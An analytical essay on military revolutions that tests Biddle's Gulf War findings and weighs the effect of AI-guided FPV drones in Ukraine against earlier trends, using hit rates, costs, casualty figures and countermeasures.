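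The Iraqis had made two especially important mistakes. They had piled sand around their vehicles instead of digging them into the ground, which made the positions visible from thousands of metres away and gave no protection, because American tank rounds went straight through the sand. Their forward observers also gave no warning of the attack. Weeks of bombing had taught the crews to leave their vehicles and shelter when explosions began, so many tanks were probably empty when the Americans opened fire.

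The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, had built a detailed computer model of the battle. Biddle used it to see what happened when he removed the mistakes or the American advantages. The regiment had 68 armoured vehicles, and the simulated losses were as follows.

| Iraqi warning | Iraqi positions | American side | American vehicles lost |
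|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sand piles | As in the real battle | 2 |
| None | Dug in | As in the real battle | 5 |
| In time | Sand piles | As in the real battle | About 2 |
| In time | Dug in | As in the real battle | Almost 50 |
| None | Sand piles | No thermal sights | 16 |
| In time | Sand piles | No thermal sights | 39 |
| None | Sand piles | No thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
| None | Sand piles | Full equipment, but a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

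With full American equipment, correcting either Iraqi mistake alone made little difference, but correcting both raised American losses from 2 vehicles to almost 50. Thermal sights, which detect heat, let crews see through the sandstorm but not through the ground. A properly dug-in tank stayed hidden until its own crew saw a target, so the fighting took place at short range and the Americans lost their advantage in range. Without thermal sights, the same Iraqi mistakes did less harm. Biddle concluded that new technology was widening the gap between skilled and unskilled armies and making mistakes more damaging, while changing little between armies of equal skill. He therefore expected results to vary more widely in future, with no new pattern of quick victories with few losses. He later developed the point into a general theory of force employment, meaning how troops use their weapons and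 the ground.

The simulations cover only one battle on open desert. The simulated Iraqis who made neither mistake fought as well as Americans in every other respect, which the real Iraqi army could not have done. Air power affected the simulated battle mainly by keeping crews out of their vehicles, so the simulations provide little evidence about a defender under constant observation from above. Biddle's comparisons between real forces are better evidence, especially the low losses of the Marines.

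The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) applies the lesson to AI and predicts that the human factor will matter more as AI and autonomous weapons spread. That is likely for systems that need expert users, but software that does the skilled part of a task, such as aiming, could narrow the gap between good and bad soldiers.

### The replies

International Security published three replies in 1997. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, answers them at length and not always gently.

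Daryl Press thought that either superior skill or superior technology alone would have been enough for a lopsided victory. At the Burqan oil field, Marines with older equipment had beaten off an Iraqi attack without loss, which Press took as proof that skill was enough. At Wadi al-Batin, he argued, American tanks had won at close range because Iraqi shells could not get through their armour. Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, and defenders normally lose fewer lives than troops attacking prepared positions, as the coalition was doing in most of its fighting. He calculated that at least 76 Iraqi tanks at Wadi al-Batin had scored only four to eleven hits, yet still knocked out four American tanks by hitting the thinner armour at the sides and rear. Press had also classed 1967 and 1991 together as lopsided victories, ignoring the tenfold difference in losses that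 Biddle wanted to explain. Press's view may still be good enough for a planner who only wants to know whether the United States would have won easily.

The other critics gave more credit to the bombing. Thomas Keaney argued that it had left Iraqi troops unable or unwilling to respond, and that 73 Easting was an unusual battle. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts blamed the air campaign for much of the Iraqis' ineptitude and argued that the coalition's better awareness of the battlefield explained the outcome. Biddle pointed out that the Iraqis had fought little better against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious air threat. In 1991 they had also managed to move about five divisions into the American army's path after the ground attack began. His evidence that the Iraqis lacked skill is strong, but it does not show how well the same troops would have fought without weeks of bombing.

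Mahnken and Watts also described the revolution as a hypothesis whose future course was only dimly visible, so refuting its most plausible versions would not refute the idea itself. Biddle objected that a theory too vague to refute was useless for making policy. He admitted that future weapons might still bring a revolution, but put the burden of proof on those who predicted one. This seems right, because radical change is rare and preparing for it means taking money from something else. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, notes that both the "technocrats" and the "humanists" in the wider dispute believed the Gulf War had proved them right.

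### Too early to tell

In the late 1990s, Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution in Washington pointed out in *Beware the "RMA'nia!"* that precision-guided munitions and military satellite communications dated back to the Vietnam War. Weapons had long been growing more accurate and armies more spread out, and he saw no reason to call a continuation of those trends a revolution. In 1991, weather, dust and smoke had seriously degraded infrared and laser systems, even though the Iraqis used no countermeasures against advanced munitions. O'Hanlon also found that the advocates' proposals contradicted one another. Some wanted cheap sensors and munitions on existing ships and aircraft, others wanted new stealth fighters, and others expected enemy missiles to make those fighters' airfields unsafe.

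His argument from the trend can also be used to dismiss real revolutions, because almost any change looks gradual against a broad enough trend. Aircraft had flown from ships since before the First World War, so a critic in 1941 could have called the carrier a continuation of earlier practice. O'Hanlon conceded that similar scepticism might have discouraged the Germans from developing blitzkrieg.

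Hundley was more cautious in 1999, judging that it was too soon to tell. He distinguished a revolution from the breakthrough technologies that go into it. He thought the Pentagon had plenty of new technology, some new devices in trials and many new operational concepts that were mostly still on paper. In his view, new doctrine and force structure were "a very long way" off, and nothing had yet challenged any service's core competence. The Gulf War and the Pentagon's plans therefore neither established a revolution nor ruled one out.

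### Five tests

The advocates made four errors that are easy to repeat with AI. They generalised from a weak opponent. They counted inputs such as sensors, networks and budgets as if these were results. They credited technology with successes that came from skill. Most of them named no date or outcome that would have shown they were wrong.

The tests in the table guard against these errors. Most of the thresholds come from Hundley, Krepinevich, and Vickers and Martinage, but the one-year and twenty-year limits are rough judgements that come from none of them.

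| Test | Source | Threshold | What would fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of effect beyond the trend | Krepinevich; Vickers and Martinage; Brookings | On a measure chosen beforehand, a clear break from the earlier rate of improvement. A tenfold gain settles it. | The gain continues the earlier trend, or disappears in a comparison between equally skilled forces. |
| Persistence after a capable opponent adapts | Brookings; Hundley | After a year of fighting an opponent with comparable means, most of the gain remains, or the opponent has had to copy the method. | Affordable countermeasures, such as jamming or decoys, restore the earlier balance. |
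| Reorganisation of forces | Krepinevich; Hundley | Main combat units and doctrine change, and the service gives up something it valued to make room. | After twenty years of use, there are only new devices in old units, trial units or new offices. |
| Better campaign results | Biddle | A force takes or holds more ground, loses fewer people or finishes sooner than an equally skilled force would without the technology. | Strikes become faster or more numerous but the campaign goes no better, or it goes better only against a much weaker enemy. |
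| Core competence | Hundley | A leading power can no longer rely on a basic ability in most conditions, or a new ability in a new dimension of warfare alters the course of a conflict. | The old ability still works with adjustments, or the leader only gets better at what it already did best. |

Size, persistence and reorganisation are all necessary. A gain that follows the old trend is ordinary progress. If a capable opponent soon cancels a gain, earlier methods remain competitive, as Colin Gray also warned. A gain can persist even if rivals copy it. Germany lost its lead when rivals copied its armoured warfare, but the method had become indispensable. Reorganisation is included because Hundley found new doctrine and organisation in every successful technology-driven revolution.

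A revolution must also pass at least one of the other two tests, which concern core competence and the effect on campaigns. Nuclear weapons pass the core competence test, although their effect on campaigns remains untested. An innovation that improved campaigns without changing any core competence could meet Krepinevich's definition but not Hundley's. One that passed all five tests would meet both.

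No single test is enough. The effect at 73 Easting was enormous, but it depended on Iraqi mistakes. A better rifle sight can keep its value for decades without changing how armies fight. In the 1950s the US Army reorganised its divisions to fight with tactical nuclear weapons, then abandoned the design in 1961 after realising it was unlikely to use them on the battlefield. The drive on Baghdad produced excellent results against an army that the coalition had already wrecked in 1991. Even a core competence can lose value for reasons unrelated to technology. O'Hanlon expected the United States to fight mostly in cities and against irregular forces, where skill in large tank battles would count for less.

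The tests have time limits so that a claim can fail. An opponent can show within a single war whether an advantage persists, but armed forces reorganise slowly, so a negative result on reorganisation in the first decade shows only that it has not happened yet. A limit of twenty years, the longest that Casper and colleagues set for their own forecast, would have been enough for German armoured warfare but too short for the machine gun.

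## How large is the effect: AI guidance on drones in Ukraine

To judge the size of the effect, we need to measure how much better the new method is than the old one and how quickly the old one was already improving. Ukraine is the obvious place to look for both, because the two armies there use small attack drones by the million, and some of those drones now steer themselves over the last stretch to the target. According to The Insider's *General AI* (2026), Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who has founded a company that makes such drones, argues that the war has produced one of the largest revolutions in military affairs in history. Biddle (2023), in *Back In the Trenches*, replied in effect that the tools in Ukraine are sometimes new but the results mostly are not. Part of this disagreement is about what to measure.

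### Ratios and years

The simplest measure of a jump is a ratio. If a new weapon destroys ten targets for every one the old weapon destroyed, the gain is tenfold, the figure in Krepinevich's definition. A ratio leaves out how fast performance was already improving, so AI Impacts, a research group that studies abrupt technological change for clues about how AI might develop, converts the ratio into years of progress at the earlier rate.

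AI Impacts (2019) measures a discontinuity by calculating how many years of progress a new result represents at the earlier trend's average rate, then subtracting the years since the previous result. By this measure, a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once has no discontinuity.

If a measure grows by a fixed proportion *g* each year, a gain of *R* times equals log *R* ÷ log (1 + *g*) years of progress. A tenfold gain is about 47 years of progress on a measure that improves by 5 per cent a year, and 3.3 years on one that doubles every year. If the gain took a year to arrive, the discontinuity is 46 years in the first case and 2.3 in the second. An army 46 years behind its rival would be in serious trouble, but one 2.3 years behind could hope to catch up.

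Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a huge jump. Over roughly a thousand years, the best chemical explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT by weight to about twice as powerful. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, even counting the weight of the whole bomb. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equalled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years under other assumptions about the trend.

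The same study finds no clear gain per dollar. In 2014 prices, early atomic bombs cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT they could replace, excluding development costs, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. The comparison is rough, because the first price covers a complete weapon and the second only the explosive. Someone tracking the cost of explosive power in 1945 would still have missed the revolution. Explosive power per unit of weight mattered more, because it allowed one aircraft to destroy a city.

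An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and choose a measure that jumps without mattering much. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 technological trends that AI Impacts examined. Ten events in these trends were each clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress. About a third of the trends contained such a jump, but Grace's team had picked trends that looked likely to contain one. Jumps of all sizes averaged 4.6 per trend for single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 for other measures.

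One of the ten events was the Paris Gun of 1918, which fired shells about 25 miles into the air when the previous record was around one mile. It was a poor weapon because its barrel needed frequent replacement and it could hit nothing smaller than a city. Like a shell's altitude, the share of drones that reach their targets is a feature of the weapon, so a jump in it is weaker evidence of a revolution than a jump in enemy losses would be.

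The answer in years also depends on which curve the analyst fits to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was around 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing at a steady rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth had been speeding up, and the second assumption fits the data better. Attack drones have too short a history for anyone to be sure which curve they are on.

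### What the software does on an FPV drone

An FPV drone is usually a small quadcopter with an explosive charge, and its pilot steers by watching video from its camera. Flying one is hard because the pilot controls its tilt, heading and power by hand, often with a signal delay of two or three seconds. The last few hundred metres are the hardest. Hills and buildings block the radio link as the drone descends, and jammers near valuable targets can cut it, so the pilot often loses control just before the drone would have hit.

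Several Ukrainian companies sell a module that takes over at this point. The module is often a chip loaded with software, sometimes with a camera, and is usually smaller than a bar of soap, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS. The software can do three things.

**Recognising a target.** Developers train a neural network on labelled footage of tanks, trucks, guns and soldiers. On the drone, the network searches each video frame for similar shapes and marks likely targets on the pilot's screen. By early 2025, the recognition range had grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions. Ukrainian companies prefer several small networks to one large one because the cheap chips on a drone cannot run a large one quickly enough.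 They retrain the networks as Russian camouflage changes.

The pilot chooses a target and flips a switch. In the module made by the company The Fourth Law, a red square appears around the target, one algorithm tracks it from frame to frame, and another flies the drone. A neural network keeps updating the target's outline as it moves. The drone no longer needs its radio link from this point. With VGI-9, another widely used system, the pilot can still nudge the drone towards thinner armour while the link lasts.

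A December 2025 New York Times report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes such an attack in Borysivka. A Bumblebee, a drone made by Schmidt's company, lost contact with its crew while diving at a building that Russian soldiers were using. It kept correcting its heading and speed and hit an outside wall.

**Navigating without satellites.** Jamming often makes satellite positioning useless near the front. Software can instead estimate the drone's movement from how the ground shifts between video frames, or match the camera's view against stored satellite images. Ukraine's long-range drones depend on such navigation to get deep into Russia. It matters less on an FPV drone's short flight, and The Fourth Law still listed it as a future step in 2025. VGI-9 had a simpler substitute that held the drone's height, speed and direction until it left the jammed area.

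A person picked the target in all of these systems. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that tracks the fighting, found in June 2025 that drones with such software still needed an operator to do this.

### From 15 per cent to 75

CSIS reports that self-steering raises the share of drones that successfully engage their target from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The midpoints of these ranges give a fivefold gain, though CSIS's own summary puts it at three to four times.

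The figures come from interviews. Several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that they were right, though the companies sell the product. Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing similar crews attacking similar targets with and without the module. The AI-guided drones were also rare at the time, so the best crews may have had them first, and Russian troops had little practice against them.

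Other sources give similar numbers but add little support. A Ukrainian official had already predicted about 80 per cent in July 2024, according to a Reuters report cited by the Christian Science Monitor. Schmidt's company claims a direct-hit rate of over 70 per cent for the Bumblebee, but DroneXL (2026) notes that the figure comes from a sales pamphlet.

The success rate without AI guidance is just as uncertain. CSIS's interviewees put it at 10–15 per cent for most missions by small, cheap FPV drones, and 30–50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. The official who spoke to Reuters gave 30–50 per cent for most units and as low as 10 per cent for new pilots, and said rates had fallen, mainly because of jamming. The module therefore multiplies the success rate by seven or eight compared with a new pilot, and by about two compared with a skilled one. Some of that gain only recovers what drones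 had lost to jamming.

This pattern is the reverse of what Biddle found in the Gulf War, where technology helped the more skilled side most. Here the software does the skilled part of flying. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the self-steering functions in half an hour to a day, while ordinary FPV flying takes many hours of practice. For Ukraine, which is short of soldiers and has had to train pilots quickly, this may matter more than any gain for its best crews. But between two armies with good pilots, the advantage shrinks to roughly twofold.

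A drone that reaches its target may also fail to destroy it. Operators told CSIS that they expected a hit within a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone would probably hit the tank or trench but not necessarily its weak spot. The maker of one module, ZIR, gives its precision as roughly 90 centimetres, enough to miss an open hatch. In the Borysivka attack, it was unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone, although piloted drones had missed the building and the crew expected the Russians to leave it.

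The table illustrates the effect on cost by combining separate sources. The arrival rates are the midpoints of CSIS's ranges, and the prices of $500 for a drone and $300 for a module are round-number assumptions. The last row uses $100 for the module because CSIS reports that The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100.

| Drone and pilot | Price per drone | Chance of arriving | Cost per arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
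| Typical pilot, no module | $500 | 15% | About $3,300 |
| Skilled pilot, no module | $500 | 40% | $1,250 |
| With a $300 module | $800 | 75% | About $1,070 |
| With a $100 module | $600 | 75% | $800 |

Even the more expensive module cuts the cost of getting a drone to its target by about two-thirds with a typical pilot, but by less than 15 per cent with a skilled one. The module saves a larger share on a more expensive drone, because its price is a smaller part of the total. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Ukraine has allocated about €30 billion for 9 million drones in 2026. The average is over €3,000 each, presumably because the total includes larger types. The table leaves out the crew's time and the risk to them, both of which fall when a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of the eight or nine in CSIS's figures.

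Most of the fall in the price of a hit came before AI, however. The American Javelin missile, in service since 1996, also homes in on its target without further help from the soldier who fired it, but each missile costs something like $100,000. Piloted FPV drones had already cut that by a factor of about thirty, to $3,300 for each drone that reaches its target, and the AI module cuts it by another factor of three. This comparison overstates the savings from drones, which carry a much smaller charge and may need several hits to destroy a tank, but the switch to cheap drones still lowered the price more than the module did.

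### Measured against the trend

Converting these gains into years of progress requires an earlier rate of progress. The hit rate of piloted drones can't provide one, because it was falling. The number of drone hits is a better candidate, since Ukraine's defence ministry counts strikes that crews have confirmed on video. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026) gives 819,737 hits for 2025, or about 68,000 a month. Oliynyk's *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far* (2026) was published on 22 June, which implies about 140,000 a month, so the monthly rate had doubled in less than a year.

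If a measure doubles every year, a fivefold gain equals 2.3 years of progress and a twofold gain equals one year. If it improves by 5 per cent a year, the same gains equal 33 and 14 years. This comparison may slightly understate the effect of AI guidance, which may already have contributed to the doubling. But Ukrainian companies built more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, almost all without AI, so growth was steep before AI guidance spread.

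By this estimate, the gain from AI guidance is real but less than tenfold, and it looks more like a year or two of fast progress than a break with the trend. The rise of cheap drones is more plausibly a discontinuity, so it is important to separate the two effects, a distinction missing from most public claims.

### The drones' share and AI's share

Ukrainian officials credit drones with most of the damage to Russian forces, but their percentages measure different things. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in January 2026 that drones accounted for over 80 per cent of strikes on enemy targets, according to Euromaidan Press' *Drones now account for over 80% of all strikes on enemy targets* (2026). Those targets include people, vehicles and equipment. In June the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, gave a figure of over 90 per cent, which is a share of enemy losses in Oliynyk's translation but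 a share of strikes in Glavnoe's *Fedorov* (2026).

By the summer, drones accounted for about 95 per cent of Russian losses along the front, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. In September Fedorov, who had by then left the defence ministry, gave 95 per cent as their share of battlefield strikes, according to Thomas (2026) in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. The army's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, gave a lower estimate in February 2026, saying that drones supplied about 60 per cent of the firepower along the front and artillery about 40 per cent, according to UNITED24 Media. Kyiv Independent (2026) attributes around 80 per cent of casualties on both sides to small drones.

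These counts probably overstate drones' share somewhat. Drones film their own strikes, and units earn recognition for hits they can prove, whereas an artillery shell may kill someone off camera. A drone crew may also get credit for finishing off a vehicle that a mine had already stopped. Still, the estimates of drones' share of casualties are all high enough that drones would remain the main cause even after a correction of ten or twenty percentage points.

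Very little of this was due to AI, at least until 2025. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half of one per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance.

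Breaking Defense described this ambition as "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which is too high if the total number of drones stays the same. If half the drones become four times as likely to hit and the other half do not change, the fleet makes two and a half times as many hits. A twelvefold gain would also require flying nearly five times as many drones.

The share of hits due to AI depends heavily on how many drones have it. Suppose a guided drone reaches its target five times as often as a piloted one. In 2024, when guided drones were 0.5 per cent of the fleet, they would have made about 2.5 per cent of the hits. At a tenth of the fleet they would make more than a third of the hits, and at half of it, five-sixths. Neither Zelenskyy's nor Fedorov's totals separate guided strikes from piloted ones, so outsiders cannot tell which of these shares is closest to the truth.

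A rough calculation suggests that guided drones were not yet dominant in early 2026. At its pace in the first half of the year, Ukraine would make about 1.7 million hits in 2026, or 19 for every 100 of the 9 million drones it planned to buy. If half of those drones had been guided attack drones arriving 75 per cent of the time, the figure should have been nearer 45. Many of the drones are for reconnaissance or shooting down other drones, which lowers the figure, and some bombers make several hits each, which raises it. The calculation cannot rule out widespread guidance, but it provides no evidence that the whole fleet had reached CSIS's rates.

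Use has grown since then. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) described autonomous drones repeatedly hitting Russian supply lines in July, among them the Hornet, another product of Schmidt's company. In October LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reported that AI drones were becoming more common in the war generally. Neither article gives the number of strikes.

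Russia also uses the technology and may be going further in letting software choose the target. Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage of a Russian drone that, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026), had picked its own target. Such wreckage can prove that a drone was able to choose a target, but it is much harder to prove from it that no operator confirmed the choice.

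On 2 December 2026 Russian forces struck Kyiv with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, Kryzhanivska reports. Some Russian designs can also find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* considers Russia the closest to full autonomy, with its V2U drone, but says nobody has yet fielded a system that can carry out every step towards a goal it is given. The evidence suggests that autonomous strikes are increasing, but it is not enough to estimate how many there have been or how often they succeed.

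### Biddle's comparison with earlier wars

Biddle asked whether armies in Ukraine were losing equipment faster than armies had in earlier wars, rather than how often a weapon hits. In the first 350 days of the invasion, Russia lost between 1,688 tanks, the number the open-source group Oryx had confirmed from photographs, and 3,253, the number Ukraine claimed. That was 50 to 96 per cent of the tanks it had committed. Ukraine lost at least 459 of about 900 tanks, or 51 per cent.

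| Army and period | Tanks lost, as a share of those it started with |
|---|---|
| Russia, first 350 days of the invasion | 50–96% |
| Ukraine, first 350 days of the invasion | At least 51% |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | 109% |
| Soviet Union, 1944 | 80% |
| Germany, 1944 | 122% |

The rates for the Second World War can exceed 100 per cent because factories kept replacing the losses. Biddle concluded that losses in Ukraine were not unusual for a major war. He thought armies had reduced the effect of the new weapons by adapting, mostly by changing their behaviour. In a shorter version for Military Times, Biddle (2023) accepted that armed forces would have to keep changing, but saw a weaker case for dramatic, discontinuous change than many people assumed.

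His figures end in early 2023, before FPV drones had become the main cause of casualties. Tank losses are also a worse measure now, because both armies keep most of their tanks away from the front. Soldier losses allow a rough update. By the Ukrainian count, drone pilots killed or seriously injured more than 240,000 Russian soldiers in 2025. That is equal to about a third of the more than 700,000 troops Vladimir Putin said Russia had at the front that September. Fedorov's figure for the first half of 2026 was about 167,000 killed or seriously wounded. At that rate, the full-year total would equal about half of Putin's number.

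These losses are heavy, though Ukraine has an incentive to overstate them, and they are within the range of the Second World War. In 1943 the Red Army's killed, wounded and sick outnumbered the average strength of its forces at the front. The comparison is loose because the Soviet total includes light wounds and illness. But there is no sign in the figures for 2025 and 2026 of a loss rate many times higher than before, so on this measure Biddle's argument has held up, even though different weapons now cause the casualties.

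Hits also grew faster than casualties. In 2025 Ukrainian drones made about 3.4 hits for every Russian they killed or seriously injured. In the first half of 2026 they made nearly five, and more than that if Fedorov's 167,000 includes losses to other weapons. Monthly hits roughly doubled while monthly casualties rose by about half. Crews may have hit more equipment, robots and empty positions, or Russian soldiers may have become better at surviving a hit nearby. In either case, a higher hit rate may not mean an equal gain in military effect.

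However, a loss rate is a poor measure of a weapon's deadliness, because it also depends on how much soldiers expose themselves. If a drone makes open ground deadly, sensible troops stay out of the open, and their losses may hardly rise even though they can no longer do what they used to. Biddle attributes the ordinary loss rates to this adaptation. Russian infantry now often advance in groups of two or three. If groups this small still suffer losses on this scale, the weapons they face are probably deadlier than the comparison with 1943 suggests, and most of the increase in deadliness came from drones with human pilots.

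## Does the advantage last: jamming, decoys and other countermeasures

Even a large advantage may last only until the enemy finds a way to counter it. Gray (1996), in *The Changing Nature of Warfare?*, gave several reasons to expect this, at a time when many American officers believed their lead in information would last. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, applied Gray's reasons to drones.

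Enemies study methods that succeed, so in Gray's words "what worked yesterday might not work tomorrow, precisely because it worked yesterday". Technology also spreads, and faster when it comes from commercial firms. A new ability creates a new weakness, since an army that relies on a flow of data suffers more when the flow stops. Older weapons stay useful, and Gray expected the new networks to help them as well as work alone. He also warned forecasters that change does not follow a straight line and that historical analogies can mislead.

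The list leaves out how long an advantage takes to fade and how much the enemy must spend to end it. Siege guns and submarines give some idea of both. In 1494 Charles VIII of France invaded Italy with mobile guns that took only hours or days to break walls that had held out for months or years in earlier sieges. Over the next generation, Italian engineers built fortresses with low, thick, earth-backed walls that absorbed the shot, and angled bastions from which defenders could fire on every approach. These fortresses were expensive. Siena began fortifying its territory in the 1550s, spent so much that it had too little left for an army, and surrendered in 1555.

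In February 1917 Germany resumed sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning, and in April its submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping. Britain then began sending merchant ships in escorted convoys. In a large ocean a submarine was hardly more likely to find forty ships together than one, and a submarine that found a convoy also had to face its escorts. Submarines sank fewer than one in a hundred of the ships that sailed in convoy. But these ships had to wait for one another, sail at the speed of the slowest and arrive together at ports that could not unload them quickly.

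After the First World War the major navies tended to underrate the submarine, as Krepinevich notes in The National Interest, and they had to fight the same contest again from 1939. The siege gun kept its initial advantage for about a generation and the submarines of 1917 kept theirs for a few months, but their opponents went on paying for walls and escorts long afterwards.

### Why firepower kills fewer soldiers than it could

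In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle uses his theory of force employment to explain why armies keep arriving at much the same answer. By 1914 firepower had made it suicidal for massed troops to cross open ground, and by 1918 armies had worked out a response that Biddle calls the modern system. Later weapons have mostly increased the distance at which exposure is deadly, and he thinks the modern system still works.

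Soldiers in this system spread out and move between cover in small groups, while other groups fire at the defenders to keep their heads down. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. On a larger scale, defenders arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves, and attackers thin out most of their front to concentrate on a narrow part of it. A weapon can only hit what its crew can find and reach, so even a much more accurate one gains little against troops who offer few targets.

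Biddle expects new weapons to hurt unskilled armies far more than skilled ones, as in his study of the Gulf War. Many armies fail to master the skilled way of fighting because it is complicated and has political drawbacks. For example, junior leaders must be free to act on their own, which some governments don't want.

Biddle's figures for artillery, in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), fit the prediction. He calculated that Ukrainian artillery, using drones to find targets, had caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds. By his figures, artillery caused about three casualties per hundred rounds in the Second World War and two in the First. He saw a nearly steady rise of 0.05 casualties per hundred rounds each year. The rise was somewhat faster after 1945 than before, at roughly 0.06 a year against 0.04, but the difference is too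 small to suggest a break in the trend. The calculation relies on Ukraine's own count of Russian casualties and on an assumption that artillery caused 85 per cent of them.

If an army suffers terrible losses, a supporter of this theory can always explain them by saying the army had not mastered the modern system. To test the theory fairly, an analyst has to judge the army's skill from something other than its losses, such as its training or how it combines its weapons.

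### From radio to cable to software

Ukraine began the war with Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones, which destroyed Russian columns in the first weeks. According to *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* (Fried, 2025), the TB2s now mostly patrol the Black Sea because Russian air defences can shoot them down too easily. In June 2022 the United States supplied HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher whose rockets steer by satellite signals. Russian units later learned to jam the signals, which made the rockets much less accurate. By mid-2023 Ukraine was losing roughly 10,000 drones a month, most of them small.

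In 2023 FPV drones depended on a radio link, and their crews mostly used two frequency bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz, so troops could protect themselves with a jammer tuned to those bands. Over the next two years crews spread out across frequencies from 300–400 up to 1,200 megahertz, according to Molloy's interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, manufacturers and others in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*. Covering this range takes many more jammers, and neither army has enough along the front. Enemy soldiers with portable receivers could also watch the drones' analogue video to see where they were heading, and crews began replacing it with digital links that hop between frequencies.

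On 7 March 2024 Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, identified Russian FPV drones connected to their pilots by a thin fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. Molloy writes that Ukraine copied the idea within a week, but one of Molloy's interviewees says that Ukrainians had built such a drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000, and that production grew from nothing only in 2024–25. So copying a prototype took days, but making the cable in quantity took a year or more. By January 2026 both sides typically flew these drones 15 to 25 kilometres, and some reports now put the range at 40 to 50 kilometres.

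The cable has drawbacks. The spool is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive, and the cable catches on trees. In the wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region, Russian pilots had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns.

AI guidance is another way to counter jamming, which helps explain why pilots and makers disagree about its value. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) reports little enthusiasm for "pixel lock", software that holds a drone on the patch of the image the pilot has marked. A weapons officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment told Watling in August 2025 that his pilots would never use it while they had video, because for most targets "it leads to a massive reduction in effectiveness". The exceptions were air defence systems, antennas and other drones, which have regular outlines.

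Both accounts could be true. Software may be far better than a pilot who has lost the video feed and worse than a good pilot who still has it. Some pilots may also be describing simple trackers rather than the neural networks that companies now sell. Part of the gain from AI guidance only makes up for jamming, so a cheap fibre-optic drone with a human pilot would remove that part, at least within the cable's range.

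AI guidance doesn't help against physical defences. Ukrainian engineers hang nets over supply roads, and gun crews surround their positions with mesh screens that they open only to fire. Smoke and fog hide targets from a drone's camera whether a person or software is steering. Assault troops prefer to move around dawn and dusk, when the ground and the objects on it are at similar temperatures and show up poorly on thermal cameras. A tank with added armour can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with damage that its crew can repair. Drones can also destroy other drones. In February 2024 a Ukrainian unit destroyed a fixed-wing drone with an FPV for the first time, and interceptor drones have since become an ordinary part of air defence.

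Both armies also attack drone pilots. A pilot has to stay still while flying, and even one who controls the drone by cable can be found. Russian strikes have pushed Ukrainian pilots back from the front, so most FPV kills now happen within three kilometres of Ukraine's forward positions, on either side of the line.

### How many drones get through

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's FPV drones had failed to reach their targets in 2024. Greenwood, in *What Military Revolution?*, cites this estimate as evidence that the drones' performance has been exaggerated, and attributes the failures to jamming, weather, terrain and pilot error. But the other 20 to 40 per cent arrived. At $500 a drone, each arrival cost $1,250 to $2,500, which is still cheap.

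Newer figures measure slightly different things. RUSI researchers reported in 2026 that only about 10 per cent of Ukraine's long-range strike drones reach well-defended targets in Russia, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Those drones fly hundreds of kilometres and face air defences that FPV drones never meet. Near the front, drones often hit equipment without destroying it. Ukrainian analysts told Watling that drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian guns as public claims suggested, because Russian crews recovered and repaired the rest.

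Ukraine has made up for its drones' low hit rate by sending more of them. Its forces used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025, by Molloy's count, up from about 10,000 in 2024. If a new jammer halves the share of drones that arrive, the attacker can send twice as many to get the same effect. Drones are cheap enough for this, but guided missiles such as the Javelin are not. The drones' low price is much of the reason they have stayed effective, and it also explains why they remained the main cause of casualties even though most of them missed.

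Fried finds that an advantage in this contest can disappear within weeks and that a drone's software needs updating every four to six weeks. Fried therefore sees drones as a continuation of the old cycle of weapon and countermeasure rather than a decisive revolution. But those figures apply to a particular frequency or software version, and the method can outlast both. Small attack drones as a class have dominated the front for more than two years, against an opponent that jams them, shoots at them and hides from them every day.

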